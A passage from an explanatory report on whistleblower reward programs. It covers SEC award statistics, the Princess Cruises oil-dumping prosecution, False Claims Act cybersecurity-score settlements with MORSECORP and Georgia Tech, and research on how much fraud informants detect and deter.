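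An estimate based on money is less precise because the SEC does not normally publish the percentage it awards. According to Law360, the fiscal 2024 awards imply that the SEC collected between about $855 million and $2.55 billion in the cases concerned, depending on the percentage. For fiscal 2023 to 2026, awards of about $1.07 billion imply collections of $3.6 billion to $10.7 billion.

The sanctions totals used for comparison also need adjustment. The SEC reported $8.2 billion for fiscal 2024, but National Law Review's *Fewer Cases, Sharper Focus* (2026) attributes about 56 percent of that to one judgment against the cryptocurrency company Terraform Labs and its founder, Do Kwon. The SEC reported $17.9 billion for fiscal 2025, but Davis Polk explains that this falls to $2.7 billion without judgments in an old Ponzi scheme case and amounts that courts deemed satisfied by payments in other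 proceedings. Excluding all these amounts, sanctions for fiscal 2022 to 2025 total about $17.6 billion, and cases with awards account for between 20 and 61 percent of that.

This range is also inflated by awards for money that other agencies collected, and lowered because the SEC collects less than it orders. The count of cases is more reliable, though the higher range by money is plausible if informants are especially useful in the largest frauds. These figures don't measure how many frauds the rewards prevented.

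### Fewer actions to reward

Awards over the next few years will come largely from a smaller set of cases. The SEC (2026) reported 348 enforcement actions of all kinds for fiscal 2026, compared with 784 three years earlier, and sanctions of $1.095 billion. Courts deemed $235 million of that satisfied by another case, which leaves about $860 million. Awards, excluding those for related actions, could not exceed about $258 million even if the SEC collected the full $860 million and every dollar came from a case with an informant.

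The decline is sharper for the companies that file regular accounts with the SEC. Fewer than 7 percent of stand-alone actions in fiscal 2026 were against public companies and their subsidiaries, according to Cornerstone Research, a consultancy cited by Legal 500. That is at most 16 of 235 actions, and the lowest share since at least fiscal 2013. Unless this changes, a good tip from an employee like the one at Monsanto is less likely to lead to a case.

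The SEC attributes the decline to a choice to focus on serious fraud and harm to investors. In 2026 it formed a unit of attorneys and accountants to work on false financial reporting, which could bring more such cases. The SEC says fraud cases often take two years or more to produce results, so one year's count is weak evidence of the new unit's effectiveness. But National Law Review, citing government auditors, reports that the SEC's enforcement division lost 18 percent of its staff after the change of administration.

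The change of policy has already ended one large group of record-keeping cases. Since fiscal 2022 the SEC had brought 95 actions, with penalties of $2.3 billion, against firms that failed to preserve business messages on employees' own devices and unapproved services. The current Commission says that these cases "identified no direct investor harm" and misallocated its resources. The cases concerned missing messages rather than false records, and whether the penalties were worthwhile is debatable. But a tip that could have earned an informant a multimillion-dollar award under one chairman may earn nothing under the next, even though the law and the evidence are the same.

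The award rules have been more stable. The presumption of 30 percent dates from amendments that took effect in December 2020. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a separate agency with its own reward program, proposed changes to its whistleblower rule in July 2026 (Jaeger, 2026, *CFTC proposes to amend Whistleblower Rule, signals more enforcement activity*). The SEC did rescind its policy against letting companies that settle deny the allegations in public, so an informant may now receive an award while the former employer publicly disputes the accusation.

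### Secrecy and the role of lawyers

With some exceptions, Dodd-Frank bars the SEC from disclosing information that could reasonably be expected to identify a whistleblower. The agency typically removes the name of the enforcement action, the award percentage and other details from award orders before publishing them. The link between Monsanto and the $22 million award therefore comes from press reports.

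Alexander Platt, a law professor at the University of Kansas, criticizes this secrecy in *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (2023). He argues that the public can't properly judge a program that distributes so much money in secret. He also argues that the SEC has in effect left much of the sorting of tips to private lawyers, who have no duty to the public, and that clients of well-connected lawyers receive a disproportionate share of the awards.

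Sean McKessy's career illustrates the connections that concern Platt. McKessy was the first head of the SEC's Office of the Whistleblower and is now a partner at a law firm that represents whistleblowers, according to Phillips and Cohen's *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026). Such a lawyer may succeed more often simply because he knows what investigators need, in which case his clients' success is good for everyone. But it would be a problem if investigators read the same evidence sooner because they recognized his name. A high success rate is consistent with both explanations.

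Defenders reply that informants would not come forward without confidentiality, which the SEC calls a cornerstone of the program. In a small accounts department, the name of the case and the date of the tip could be enough to identify who sent it. Defenders also see lawyers as a useful filter, because a lawyer who earns a share of the award has a reason to turn away weak cases and would be unlikely to have filed 12,000 tips for two clients in one year.

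The case for secrecy is convincing for individual orders but much less so for annual totals. The SEC could report how many of the covered actions that led to awards each year involved false accounts, or the average percentage it paid in large cases, without identifying anyone. Its fiscal 2025 report gives neither figure, so people outside the agency can't tell how many of that year's 31 actions exposed a false record.

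## Ships' oil record books and defence contractors' security scores

Two smaller areas of enforcement are easier to study than the SEC's awards because court papers and settlements identify the false document. US courts reward people who report false pollution logs on ships, and relators use the False Claims Act against defence contractors, which score their own computer security and file the score with the government.

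### The oil record book and the bypass pipe

Oil and water leak from a ship's machinery and collect at the bottom of the engine room as oily bilge water. Under MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, a ship may pump this water into the sea only if it contains less than 15 parts per million of oil and the ship's oily water separator, oil monitor and alarm are working. Otherwise the engineers have to store the waste and pay to unload it in port. Larger ships must also keep an oil record book, in which the engineers enter every discharge of bilge water overboard and every transfer to a holding tank.

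Some crews pump untreated waste overboard through a pipe or hose that bypasses the separator, known in the industry as a "magic pipe", and leave the discharge out of the oil record book. By the time an inspector boards in the next port, the waste is gone, the crew may have taken the pipe apart, and the book looks complete. Prosecutors wrote in the Department of Justice's *Government's Sentencing Memorandum in Support of the Plea Agreement* (2017) that crews usually do this at night in the middle of the ocean, so only the engine-room staff are likely to know.

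Passengers are unlikely to notice a hose in the engine room, but other kinds of dumping are easier to see. In 1993 Princess Cruises paid a $500,000 fine for throwing plastic garbage bags into the sea off Florida, in the first US prosecution under the treaty. A passenger who filmed the bags going overboard received half of the fine.

### Why prosecutors charge the false book

The United States generally can't prosecute a foreign ship for dumping oil on the high seas. But the ship brings its oil record book into port, where the US Coast Guard inspects it. Knowingly failing to keep an accurate book is a crime under the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships, the US law that implements MARPOL. Lying to the inspectors can be a separate offence.

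*DOJ Reaffirms Expands Vessel Pollution Initiative*, the law firm Winston & Strawn's account of a Justice Department presentation, states that "it is the lying that provides the basis for these prosecutions". Without the lying, the United States would have jurisdiction only if the discharge took place in its own waters. Grasso and Fennell, who write about the same cases for the shipping industry, say that prosecutors also charge conspiracy and obstruction of justice where their authority over the discharge itself is doubtful.

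Basing the charge on the false record book also makes the case easier to prove. Prosecutors have to show that the book was inaccurate and that the people responsible for it knew, but they don't have to find the oil or show that it harmed anything.

The court may pay up to half of the fine to the person whose information led to the conviction, a larger share than the False Claims Act or the SEC program offers. But there is no minimum, so a judge can refuse to pay anything. Informants don't have to file a lawsuit, but they depend on prosecutors to bring and win a criminal case.

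### The engineer's evidence against Princess

Christopher Keays, a 27-year-old Scot, was working his first job after maritime academy, as a junior engineer on the cruise ship *Caribbean Princess*. On August 26, 2013, the ship was about 23 nautical miles off England. A tank of oily bilge water had been nearly full for days because the separator's alarm kept going off when Keays tried to empty it. That afternoon he saw a flexible hose leading into the top of a tank for graywater, the waste water from kitchens, sinks and showers. He photographed and filmed the hose with his phone.

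He then photographed a graph on the engine control room computer. According to the statement of facts that Princess accepted in the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), the computer showed the contents of the bilge water tank falling from 56.1 to 10 cubic metres in an hour and 40 minutes. The separator could process at most 5 cubic metres an hour, so in that time it could have removed no more than

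5 × 100/60 = 8.3 cubic metres

The computer greatly exaggerated the drop because nobody had updated it after an earlier change to the tank. The crew had actually discharged about 16 cubic metres, or 4,227 gallons. That was still almost twice what the separator could have handled, so Keays's conclusion was right.

The ship's instruments also showed the separator running during the discharge, with steady oil readings and no alarms. Keays realized that the engineers were pumping clean water through it to create an electronic record of a lawful discharge that would account for the missing waste. The monitor's readings were accurate, because the water passing through it was clean, but the test was staged, as with Volkswagen's emissions results. The oil record book was false because it left out the real discharge.

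Some honest records survived. On every four-hour watch, a crew member measured the tanks and wrote down the result by hand, and these sheets also showed the drop. An inspector could have compared them with the separator's capacity and found the same discrepancy that Keays did, but only with a reason to pick out that afternoon from years of entries.

Princess's own environmental officers compared the oil record book with a meter that counted the water going overboard. The two records always agreed because engineers, without the officers' knowledge, had calculated the entries in the book from the meter instead of measuring the tanks. Princess and its parent company, Carnival, told prosecutors that crews on other ships in the group had made the same kind of calculation without meaning to hide illegal discharges, and prosecutors agreed not to charge the companies for it. If that account is right,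 those books were inaccurate but not knowingly false.

### The cover-up and the investigation

Keays contacted Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency, resigned and left the ship at Southampton. The chief engineer learned of the coming inspection from a surveyor who was on board for another reason. Senior engineers had the bypass removed, sent some of the crew ashore so that they could not be interviewed, and told others to lie. The bypass was gone when the British inspectors came on August 28, two days after the discharge, but Keays had photographed it in place, so they could prove that someone had removed it.

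The British agency passed the evidence to the US Coast Guard, which inspected the ship in New York on September 14. Two crew members denied knowing about the bypass because they were afraid of losing their jobs if they told the truth.

US investigators eventually found that the *Caribbean Princess* had made illegal discharges since 2005, a year after it entered service. In March 2014 other witnesses led them to an older bypass connection full of black oil. They also found two other unlawful practices on that ship and four of the company's other ships, according to the Department of Justice's *Princess Cruise Lines To Pay Largest-Ever Criminal Penalty For Deliberate Vessel Pollution*. Engineers let seawater into the system to stop the oil monitor's alarm from sounding, and they pumped spilled graywater overboard after it had mixed with oily waste. The ships' books recorded neither practice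 truthfully. Keays had worked on only one of the five ships, and his tip concerned a single afternoon.

This investigation began with much better evidence than the FDA had when Dinesh Thakur first wrote about Ranbaxy. Keays could identify a particular pipe, tank and time of day. The Coast Guard could also question the whole engine-room crew, though it took time to get truthful answers.

### The $40 million penalty and the $1 million award

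Princess agreed to plead guilty in December 2016, and Judge Patricia Seitz sentenced it in April 2017. The $40 million penalty was the largest so far for deliberate pollution from a ship. It consisted of a $30 million fine and $10 million for environmental projects. The plea agreement assigned $27 million of the fine to a conspiracy charge and $500,000 to each of six other charges. Four of the six were for failing to keep an accurate oil record book, and only these four counted towards an award under the ship pollution law. In her *Order Concerning Whistleblower Award* (2017), Seitz gave Keays the maximum:

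4 × $500,000 × ½ = $1 million

This was 2.5 percent of the total penalty, a much smaller share than Thakur received under the False Claims Act. The conspiracy charge included falsifying the same oil record book, but it came under a different law, so its fine did not count toward the award. If the whole fine had counted, Keays could have received up to $15 million. Prosecutors and the company negotiated how to divide the fine among the charges, so an informant has little influence over the amount on which a judge bases the award.

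The reward did not cause Keays to report. He told investigators he knew that awards were available only in the United States and that the ship would soon sail there. He said he went to the British authorities anyway because he could not keep silent and because his own name was in a book he now knew was false. This account comes from the prosecutors' request for his award, which naturally presents him well, but his conduct supports it. Somebody interested mainly in the money would have stayed aboard until New York. He asked for an award only later. In a letter to Seitz, he wrote that he had not considered that his career might be over before it had properly begun.

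Seitz also put Princess on probation for five years, with outside audits and a court-appointed monitor. Princess and Carnival later admitted probation violations attributable to senior managers and had to pay another $20 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Princess Cruise Lines and its Parent Company Plead Guilty*.

### How many ship cases begin with the crew

Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, produced the best-known count. It examined court records of 100 prosecutions under the ship pollution law from 1993 to 2017 and credited whistleblowers with detecting the violations in 76 of them. Whistleblower Network News published the result in *Whistleblower Detection Credited in 76% of Last 100 APPS Cases* (2018).

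The firm has an interest in a high number, and the article does not explain how it chose the 100 cases or decided whether a whistleblower was responsible. However, the Justice Department also attributed more than half of its prosecutions over oily water separators to whistleblower reports, according to Maritime Professional's *Whistleblower Awards* (2012). Crew members therefore probably start most of these cases, even if 76 percent is too high. By comparison, informants in the SEC program earned awards in fewer than one in five of the actions large enough to qualify.

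Neither figure measures how many polluting ships get caught. Prosecutors in the Princess case said that each year thousands of seafarers take part in illegal conduct or know of it, and that a "tiny minority" report it. They gave no source for the estimate, but it suggests authorities can depend heavily on informants and still miss most violations.

Courts had awarded more than $33 million to 206 whistleblowers in the law firm's 100 cases, an average of about $160,000 each. At least 70 percent of the cases came from people outside the United States, including seafarers from the Philippines, for whom the average award could be several years' pay. An engineer who refused to take part in illegal discharges from a Holland America ship received $500,000, while others received much less.

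Cases averaged more than two paid informants each. The ship law has no first-to-file bar, so a judge can reward a second engineer who confirms the first one's account. In a prosecution of the operator Sea World Management & Trading, prosecutors requested awards for six crew members and said they had encouraged other witnesses to cooperate. Such cooperation is valuable when senior officers have told everyone to deny what happened.

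The awards' share of the sanctions is less certain. The law firm counted more than $270 million in total sanctions, which would put the share at about 12 percent. In another Whistleblower Network News article, the firm's partner Stephen Kohn gave the same $33 million in awards but only $177 million in settlements, or about 19 percent. By either count, informants overall, like Keays, received far less than half of what the polluters paid.

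### Objections from the shipping industry

Maritime Professional warned that crew members had learned to "game the system". In a few cases, it said, they had gathered information for months and waited for a US port call instead of telling the person ashore their company had appointed to receive such reports. The ship keeps polluting in the meantime. The law encourages this delay, because a crew member who reports a discharge in Rotterdam earns nothing unless the United States later obtains a conviction. The SEC reduces awards for unreasonable delay, and a judge in a ship case could do the same.

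But reporting to the company first is not always safe or useful. On the *Caribbean Princess*, the chief engineer ordered the dumping. He told his subordinates that unloading the waste would cost too much and that his superior ashore would not want to pay. Waiting may also produce better evidence, because a crew member who reports a suspicious hose before photographing it gives the officers time to remove it.

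Lloyd's List's *Reliance on whistleblowers weighs on US vessel pollution cases* (2022) reports another complaint, that the government relies too much on informants to find polluters. The complaint is fair if it means the Coast Guard should look more closely at tank measurements and separator capacity, but it is a weak argument against the rewards because having fewer informants would not improve the inspections.

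An informant's greatest risk is losing their career. Prosecutors told Seitz that crew members who cooperate may never work in shipping again and may face physical harm. According to Winston & Strawn, defence lawyers objected to the government's practice of keeping foreign seafarers in the United States for many months as witnesses. The Justice Department rejected the criticism and said it had to keep them there.

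Retaliation can include further false records. In July 2025 Eagle Ship Management pleaded guilty to dumping oily waste off New Orleans from the *Gannet Bulker*. Constantine Cannon's *Ocean Dumping Whistleblowers Wanted* (2025) says the Coast Guard began its investigation after a crew member's report. The ship's officers knew who the whistleblower was and wrote false, backdated performance evaluations to discredit the report, according to the Department of Justice's *Ship Manager Pleads Guilty to Dumping Oily Waste* (2025). They also destroyed a computer printout from the engine control room. A photograph of a screen, like the one Keays took, is useful partly because the officers can't destroy it.

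### Security scores that contractors calculate themselves

Companies that handle sensitive information for the US Defense Department must protect it with the security measures listed in NIST SP 800-171, a publication of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The measures cover, for example, who can log in to a system and how a company responds to an attack. A contractor checks its own systems against the list, calculates a score and enters it in a Defense Department database. The score is 110 if every measure is in place, and missing measures can lower it to −203.

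The database shows only a number, so a reader can't tell whether a score of 104 came from a careful review or from somebody who wanted a respectable figure. To find out, the department would have to examine the contractor's computers and policies, which is the work that the contractor's own assessment is meant to save. An outside assessor can still test the systems later, whereas a tank of oily waste can be gone before an inspection, but the company may have improved its systems by then.

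MORSECORP, an aerospace engineering company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, filed a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142. Scores range from 110 to −203, so MORSECORP had reported missing 6 of 313 points when, by the consultant's calculation, it was missing 252. The company did not correct the score until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. It admitted these facts when it settled in March 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

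MORSECORP also admitted that it had not fully implemented the required measures between January 2018 and February 2023, and that some of the gaps could have led to serious break-ins or theft of defence information. It had used an outside email service without making sure the service met the department's security requirements.

These admissions do not establish that anybody knew the score of 104 was wrong in January 2021. A small company could have misunderstood the requirements, although that would hardly explain an error of 246 points. Once an outside assessment produced a lower score in July 2022, the company could no longer claim ignorance. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes the case as the first False Claims Act settlement based on a contractor's failure to update its score after such an assessment. A record can therefore start as a mistake and become knowingly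 false when its keeper learns of the error and does not correct it.

The relator was Kevin Berich, MORSECORP's head of security, according to Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*. The news site SecurityWeek reported that, according to his lawyers, he raised concerns in January 2023, including that the company had inflated its score. The government served its subpoena about two months later. As at Ranbaxy, a consultant had already found the problem but reported it to the company paying for the work. The Defense Department's database still listed the score as 104.

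The company agreed to pay $4.6 million, and Berich's share was $851,000, or 18.5 percent. He waited a little over two years. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025) counts this as the ninth settlement since the Justice Department began a campaign against false security claims in 2021. The two largest were for about $11 million each, so these cases are small compared with those in the drug industry.

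### Georgia Tech's denial

Christopher Craig and Kyle Koza, who had worked on Georgia Tech's cybersecurity team, filed a qui tam suit in July 2022. According to Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech 'Worked Hard to Educate' DOJ* (2025), they alleged that the university had fabricated scores it sent to the Defense Department. They also alleged that the university had "hundreds of contracts" with the department and had failed to apply the required security measures properly.

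The government intervened in February 2024 with a narrower case. It focused mainly on one laboratory, according to Arnold & Porter's *School's Back in Session* (2025). The government alleged that the Astrolavos Lab had failed to install, update or run antivirus software while doing sensitive cyber-defence research, according to Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Tech, Justice Department Finalize Fraud Settlement* (2025).

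Georgia Tech denied the allegations throughout. In a statement quoted in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Tech settles federal lawsuit after alleged cybersecurity violations* (2025), the university said the government had "mischaracterized our commitment to cybersecurity". It said it had worked hard to educate the government about its researchers' compliance and was settling to avoid the distraction of a lawsuit.

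In September 2025 the university's research corporation agreed to pay $875,000. Under the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, Craig and Koza received $201,250, or 23 percent, and kept the right to seek their legal costs from the corporation. In the agreement, the corporation "strictly denies" the allegations, and the government does not concede that its claims were unfounded.

No court decided whether Georgia Tech's scores were false. Report on Research Compliance notes that the settlement was much smaller than expected and below the $1.25 million that Pennsylvania State University had paid in an earlier case. The government may have found its evidence weak, or the contracts in dispute may have been small. Either would explain the amount, so the settlement is poor evidence that Georgia Tech invented its scores. MORSECORP's admissions are much better evidence that a security score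 can be badly wrong without the government noticing.

### A false record or a false claim for payment

Under the ship law, an inaccurate oil record book is itself an offence. Prosecutors need not show that the government lost money, and Princess could not have defended itself by arguing that the government would have paid it anyway. By contrast, a contractor's false security score violates the False Claims Act only if it is connected to a claim for payment.

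MORSECORP's contracts tied its payments partly to compliance with their security requirements, as *Government Contractor Settles FCA Case Over Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Violations* (Ridgway, Simon and colleagues, 2025) explains. The settlement covered claims for payment from January 2018 to February 2023. These were allegedly false because the company knew it had not met the security requirements of the contracts it was billing under. Its score cannot have made the earliest claims false, because it filed the score three years after them.

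A company that knowingly filed a false score of 104 but never won a contract would have obtained no money for a relator to recover. A company that did win one could still dispute materiality, as Merck did over its vaccine, if the Defense Department learned the true score and kept paying. An engineer who can prove a false entry in an oil record book faces neither problem once the ship is in a US port.

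The payment requirement does help informants in one way, because damages under the False Claims Act can grow with the value of the contracts. In a ship case, the normal maximum fine is $500,000 per charge, unless prosecutors show that the company gained, or others lost, more than $250,000. The table compares the three cases. Its award shares and waiting times are calculated from court papers, settlements and reported dates.

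| | Princess | MORSECORP | Georgia Tech |
|---|---|---|---|
| False record | Admitted | Wrong score and late correction admitted | Denied |
| Total payment | $40 million | $4.6 million | $875,000 |
| Award base | $2 million | $4.6 million | $875,000 |
| Award | $1 million | $851,000 | $201,250, for two relators |
| Award as share of total | 2.5% | 18.5% | 23% |
| Time from report to sentence or settlement | 3 years 8 months | about 2 years 2 months | about 3 years 3 months |

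Princess paid almost nine times as much as MORSECORP, but Keays received only about $150,000 more than Berich. The ship law made the false record easy to punish, but the charges and fines that prosecutors negotiated kept Keays's reward small. Berich's case needed a link to government payments, but once the company settled, his award was based on the whole settlement.

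## How much detection and deterrence the rewards added

Informants account for a larger share of ship pollution cases than of the SEC's large cases. These shares cover only the cases that the authorities brought, so they leave out the polluters and companies that nobody caught, as well as those that kept honest records for fear of an informant. The difference therefore does not show that rewards work better against ship pollution than against securities violations.

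### Enforcement, detection and deterrence

The *informants' share of enforcement* is the proportion of cases that began with an informant. The *detection rate* is the proportion of all frauds that are discovered by any means. *Deterrence* is the fraud that would have taken place without the program but did not.

Suppose 1,000 factories file false test results in a year and the regulator catches 50 of them, 40 through informants. Informants account for 80 percent of the detections, but the regulator detects only 5 percent of the frauds. If 25 of the 40 informants would have come forward without payment, and inspectors would have caught 5 of the factories reported by the other 15 anyway, the reward added 10 detections, or 1 percent of the frauds.

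The program could deter many more frauds than the number of detections it added, but no count would show them. If 1,200 factories would have falsified their results without a reward, the program prevented 200 frauds, 20 times the number of detections it added. Informants' share of enforcement can also fall even when they help catch as many factories as before. If the regulator hires better inspectors and catches another 100 factories, the informants' share drops from 80 to 27 percent.

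### Who finds the frauds that come to light

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies became public. They started from shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004, and dropped those that judges had dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. For each case, they read about 800 news articles to find out who had set events in motion. They applied this test strictly, crediting the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* for Enron rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower.

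In 64 of the cases, the company's own managers or directors revealed the fraud. The table shows who revealed the other 152. The last column gives more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements.

| Who revealed the fraud | Share of cases | Share weighted by money |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 13.8% | 15.9% |
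| Media | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| SEC | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Others | 11.2% | 7.6% |

Employees revealed more of the frauds than any other group, but still only 26 of the 216, or 12 percent. The researchers compared industries to see whether money mattered. Health care companies receive much of their revenue from the government, so their employees can often file a qui tam suit, while employees in most other industries can't. Employees revealed 41 percent of the frauds in health care and 14 percent elsewhere.

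The gap remained when the researchers allowed for regulated industries, where employees might feel more strongly about wrongdoing, and for flatter organizations, where more employees might see what executives do. But the percentages are based on small numbers. Employees were first to reveal 7 of 17 health care cases and 19 of 135 others. If somebody else had been first to reveal three of the seven, the health care figure would have been 24 percent. The comparison also can't show that a larger proportion of health care frauds came to light, because employees may have revealed frauds that an analyst or a reporter would otherwise have revealed later.

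The same data are weak evidence on whether protecting whistleblowers without paying them increases reporting. The employees' share of revelations fell from 18 to 13 percent after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act introduced its protections. But the auditors' share rose from 6 to 24 percent over the same period, which would have lowered the employees' share even if employees had reported just as many frauds. Protection may have helped, but these figures don't show that it did.

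### The frauds that nobody finds

Nobody can count undetected frauds, but the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen made an estimate possible. Andersen had audited Enron and about a fifth of all large public companies. After the Enron scandal, Andersen's former clients had to find new auditors, and reporters and investors examined them with unusual suspicion. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, compared these companies with others and counted only frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001, when the extra scrutiny started.

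Their method takes the ratio of two rates:

detection rate = frauds revealed at other companies ÷ frauds revealed at former Andersen clients

Suppose that fraud came to light at 3 percent of the former Andersen clients and 1 percent of the other companies. If both groups had committed fraud equally often, and the extra scrutiny of the Andersen clients exposed all of theirs, then the true rate is 3 percent and ordinary scrutiny finds a third of frauds. If the extra scrutiny missed some, the true rate is higher and ordinary scrutiny finds less than a third, so the ratio of the two rates is an upper limit on the share of frauds that ordinary scrutiny finds.

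The researchers' best estimate was 0.33, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45. The estimate varied with the definition of fraud, from 0.29 for securities fraud that auditors uncovered to 0.52 for cases in which the SEC had taken action over the accounts. The researchers concluded that about 10 percent of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

The estimate depends on the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies before the scandal. Earlier studies support this, having found that Andersen's clients had to correct their accounts about as often as similar companies. The frauds are also only alleged, because such suits almost always settle before a verdict.

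Together, the two studies suggest that employees expose roughly 4 percent of all frauds, if they reveal 12 percent of the known cases and a third of all cases become known. Using the 47 percent detection rate for securities fraud in general raises the estimate to nearly 6 percent. Neither figure measures the effect of the SEC's program, which began in 2011.

False regulatory records could well be detected less often than fraud at large public companies. Analysts, short sellers and reporters study those companies' accounts because they have money or reputation at stake. Nobody outside the engine room has a comparable reason to study a ship's oil record book.

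### What informants add to a case

Informants can also strengthen the authorities' cases. In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, Call, Martin and colleagues (2018) examined SEC and Justice Department actions over false financial reporting since 2002. They identified the cases with an informant partly from 934 retaliation complaints that employees had sent to the Labor Department. Where an employee had complained, companies and executives paid larger penalties, executives served longer prison sentences, and the authorities began proceedings sooner.

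An earlier version covers a longer period and gives amounts. Call, Martin and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, studied 1,133 actions between 1978 and 2012, of which 145 involved a whistleblower. After allowing for the size and seriousness of the fraud, they found that a whistleblower's involvement went with $76.96 million more in penalties for the company, $39.29 million more for its employees and nearly 22 months more in prison. They multiplied the average difference by the number of cases:

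($76.96 million + $39.29 million) × 145 = $16.86 billion

This was 21 percent of all penalties in the sample. In that version, enforcement took about 10 months longer in total when a whistleblower was involved, so whistleblowers may help the authorities start sooner but not finish sooner.

The main weakness of this evidence is that employees may be more likely to report the worst frauds, which would bring large penalties anyway. The researchers adjusted for the fall in the share price, the length of the fraud and the number of senior executives involved, but employees may know a fraud is serious for reasons these measures don't capture. The comparison also leaves out tips that led to no action. The 934 complaints date from 2002 to 2010, before the SEC offered its present rewards. The results show that information from employees is valuable, but they don't show that a reward would bring in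 more of it.

### What happens when the reward grows

A better test compares the same kind of lawsuit before and after a change in the reward. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, used three federal appeals court rulings that made qui tam suits more profitable in parts of the United States. A 1994 ruling limited the Justice Department's power to block a relator's settlement in a case it had not joined. A 2002 ruling allowed relators to recover more than the amount in their first complaint, and a 2007 ruling upheld penalties far above the government's loss.

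The researchers compared courts bound by each ruling with courts elsewhere, using 5,138 suits from 1994 to 2012. The affected courts received 6.9 percent more suits. In those courts, the Justice Department investigated the average suit for 36.5 percent longer and joined a larger share of suits, and a larger share settled. If the extra money had attracted mainly worthless accusations, the department would probably have turned more of them down quickly.

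This is the most direct evidence that larger rewards bring more suits. But the rulings could have changed the outcomes of suits that relators would have filed anyway. A company that faces larger penalties has more reason to settle, whatever the quality of the evidence against it. The rise in settlements is therefore weaker evidence that relators had good information than the Justice Department's willingness to join more cases.

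Relators can often choose among several courts, so some might have moved their suits to a more generous one. The researchers found no fall in filings at the other courts, which makes this less likely. The sample omits roughly 2,500 suits from the period that were still sealed. Above all, the study measures the effect of a modest increase in an existing reward. Introducing a reward where there was none could have a much larger effect, or a much smaller one if few employees hear about it.

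### How much fraud the programs prevented

Deterrence is the hardest quantity to measure because it consists of frauds that did not happen. The two main studies estimate it indirectly, one from signs of manipulation in company accounts and the other from what Medicare stopped paying for.

The SEC program covered all public companies at about the same time, which left none for comparison. *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) instead compares companies by their exposure to state laws modelled on the federal False Claims Act. By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had versions broad enough to cover financial fraud. If the pension fund of one of these states held shares in a company that falsified its accounts, an informant could claim that the company had defrauded the state. Companies with such shareholders already faced some risk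 from paid informants before 2011, while for others the risk was new.

Berger and Lee measured fraud with the F-score, which estimates the probability of manipulation from a company's published figures. Their summary reports that this probability fell by 12 to 22 percent at the newly exposed companies relative to the others. The state laws themselves had reduced it by 11.5 percent. The effect was larger where whistleblowers could earn more, which makes it more plausible that money was part of the cause.

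To put the result in context, Berger and Lee combined the middle of their range with an early estimate that 11.2 percent of large public companies were committing fraud:

17% × 11.2% = 1.9%

On this calculation, the SEC program prevents fraud at about 1.9 percent of large companies. With the later estimate of 10 percent, the result is 1.7 percent. Both figures assume that a lower F-score means proportionately less fraud, but companies might have learned to falsify their accounts in ways the score doesn't detect. The program introduced protection against retaliation along with the rewards, so the estimates include the effect of both. Berger and Lee did not assess the program's costs.

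Leder-Luis (2023), in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, measured savings in dollars. He grouped Medicare suits that made similar allegations and studied the four largest groups he could match to Medicare payment data. One group concerned hospitals' misuse of extra payments for unusually expensive patients. The suits in the four groups covered hundreds of companies and other providers and settled for a total of $1.9 billion.

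For each group, he estimated how much Medicare would have spent on the disputed treatment if nobody had sued. Spending on a fraudulent treatment often rises unusually fast, so few other treatments follow the same path at the same time. He therefore took treatments whose spending had risen similarly in other years, shifted their spending data in time to line up with the disputed treatment, and combined them into an artificial comparison. His estimate of deterrence is the gap between this comparison and actual spending after the first suit.

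Over five years, the gap came to $18.9 billion after subtracting higher spending on substitute treatments, or about ten times the total settlements. The four groups' individual ratios varied widely and averaged 6.8. By comparison, the federal government spent less than $108.5 million on all such enforcement in 2018. Leder-Luis separately analyzed suits over a type of spine surgery and found no evidence that the suits had harmed patients.

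The suits Leder-Luis studied were among the largest successful ones, and they represent about 7 percent of the money from whistleblower settlements in health care. Smaller suits may deter less because fewer competitors hear about them. His estimate also assumes that, without the suits, spending on the disputed treatments would have changed as spending on the comparison treatments did. If Medicare tightened its own payment rules during those years, some of the savings might have come without the suits. Leder-Luis also did not compare the False Claims Act with a system without rewards, in which the government might have brought some of these suits itself.

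Leder-Luis had to leave out suits over falsification that did not show up in Medicare's payments. When doctors stop performing an unnecessary operation, the bills for it stop too, but a drug company that stops fabricating stability test results may sell the same number of tablets at the same price. His method could not detect that improvement, so the ratio of ten to one is of little use for judging cases like Ranbaxy's.

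### Suits that benefit the public but not the relator

If deterrence is close to as large as Leder-Luis estimates, relators bring too few suits of some kinds. A relator and their lawyer compare their own costs with their share of the likely recovery, and receive nothing for the fraud the suit prevents elsewhere.

Suppose a suit has a one-in-four chance of recovering $2 million, and the relator would keep 20 percent. The suit is worth $100,000 to the relator on average, so nobody brings it if it costs $300,000 in legal work and lost income. If success also prevented fraud worth 6.8 times the recovery, the expected public saving would be

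¼ × 6.8 × $2 million = $3.4 million

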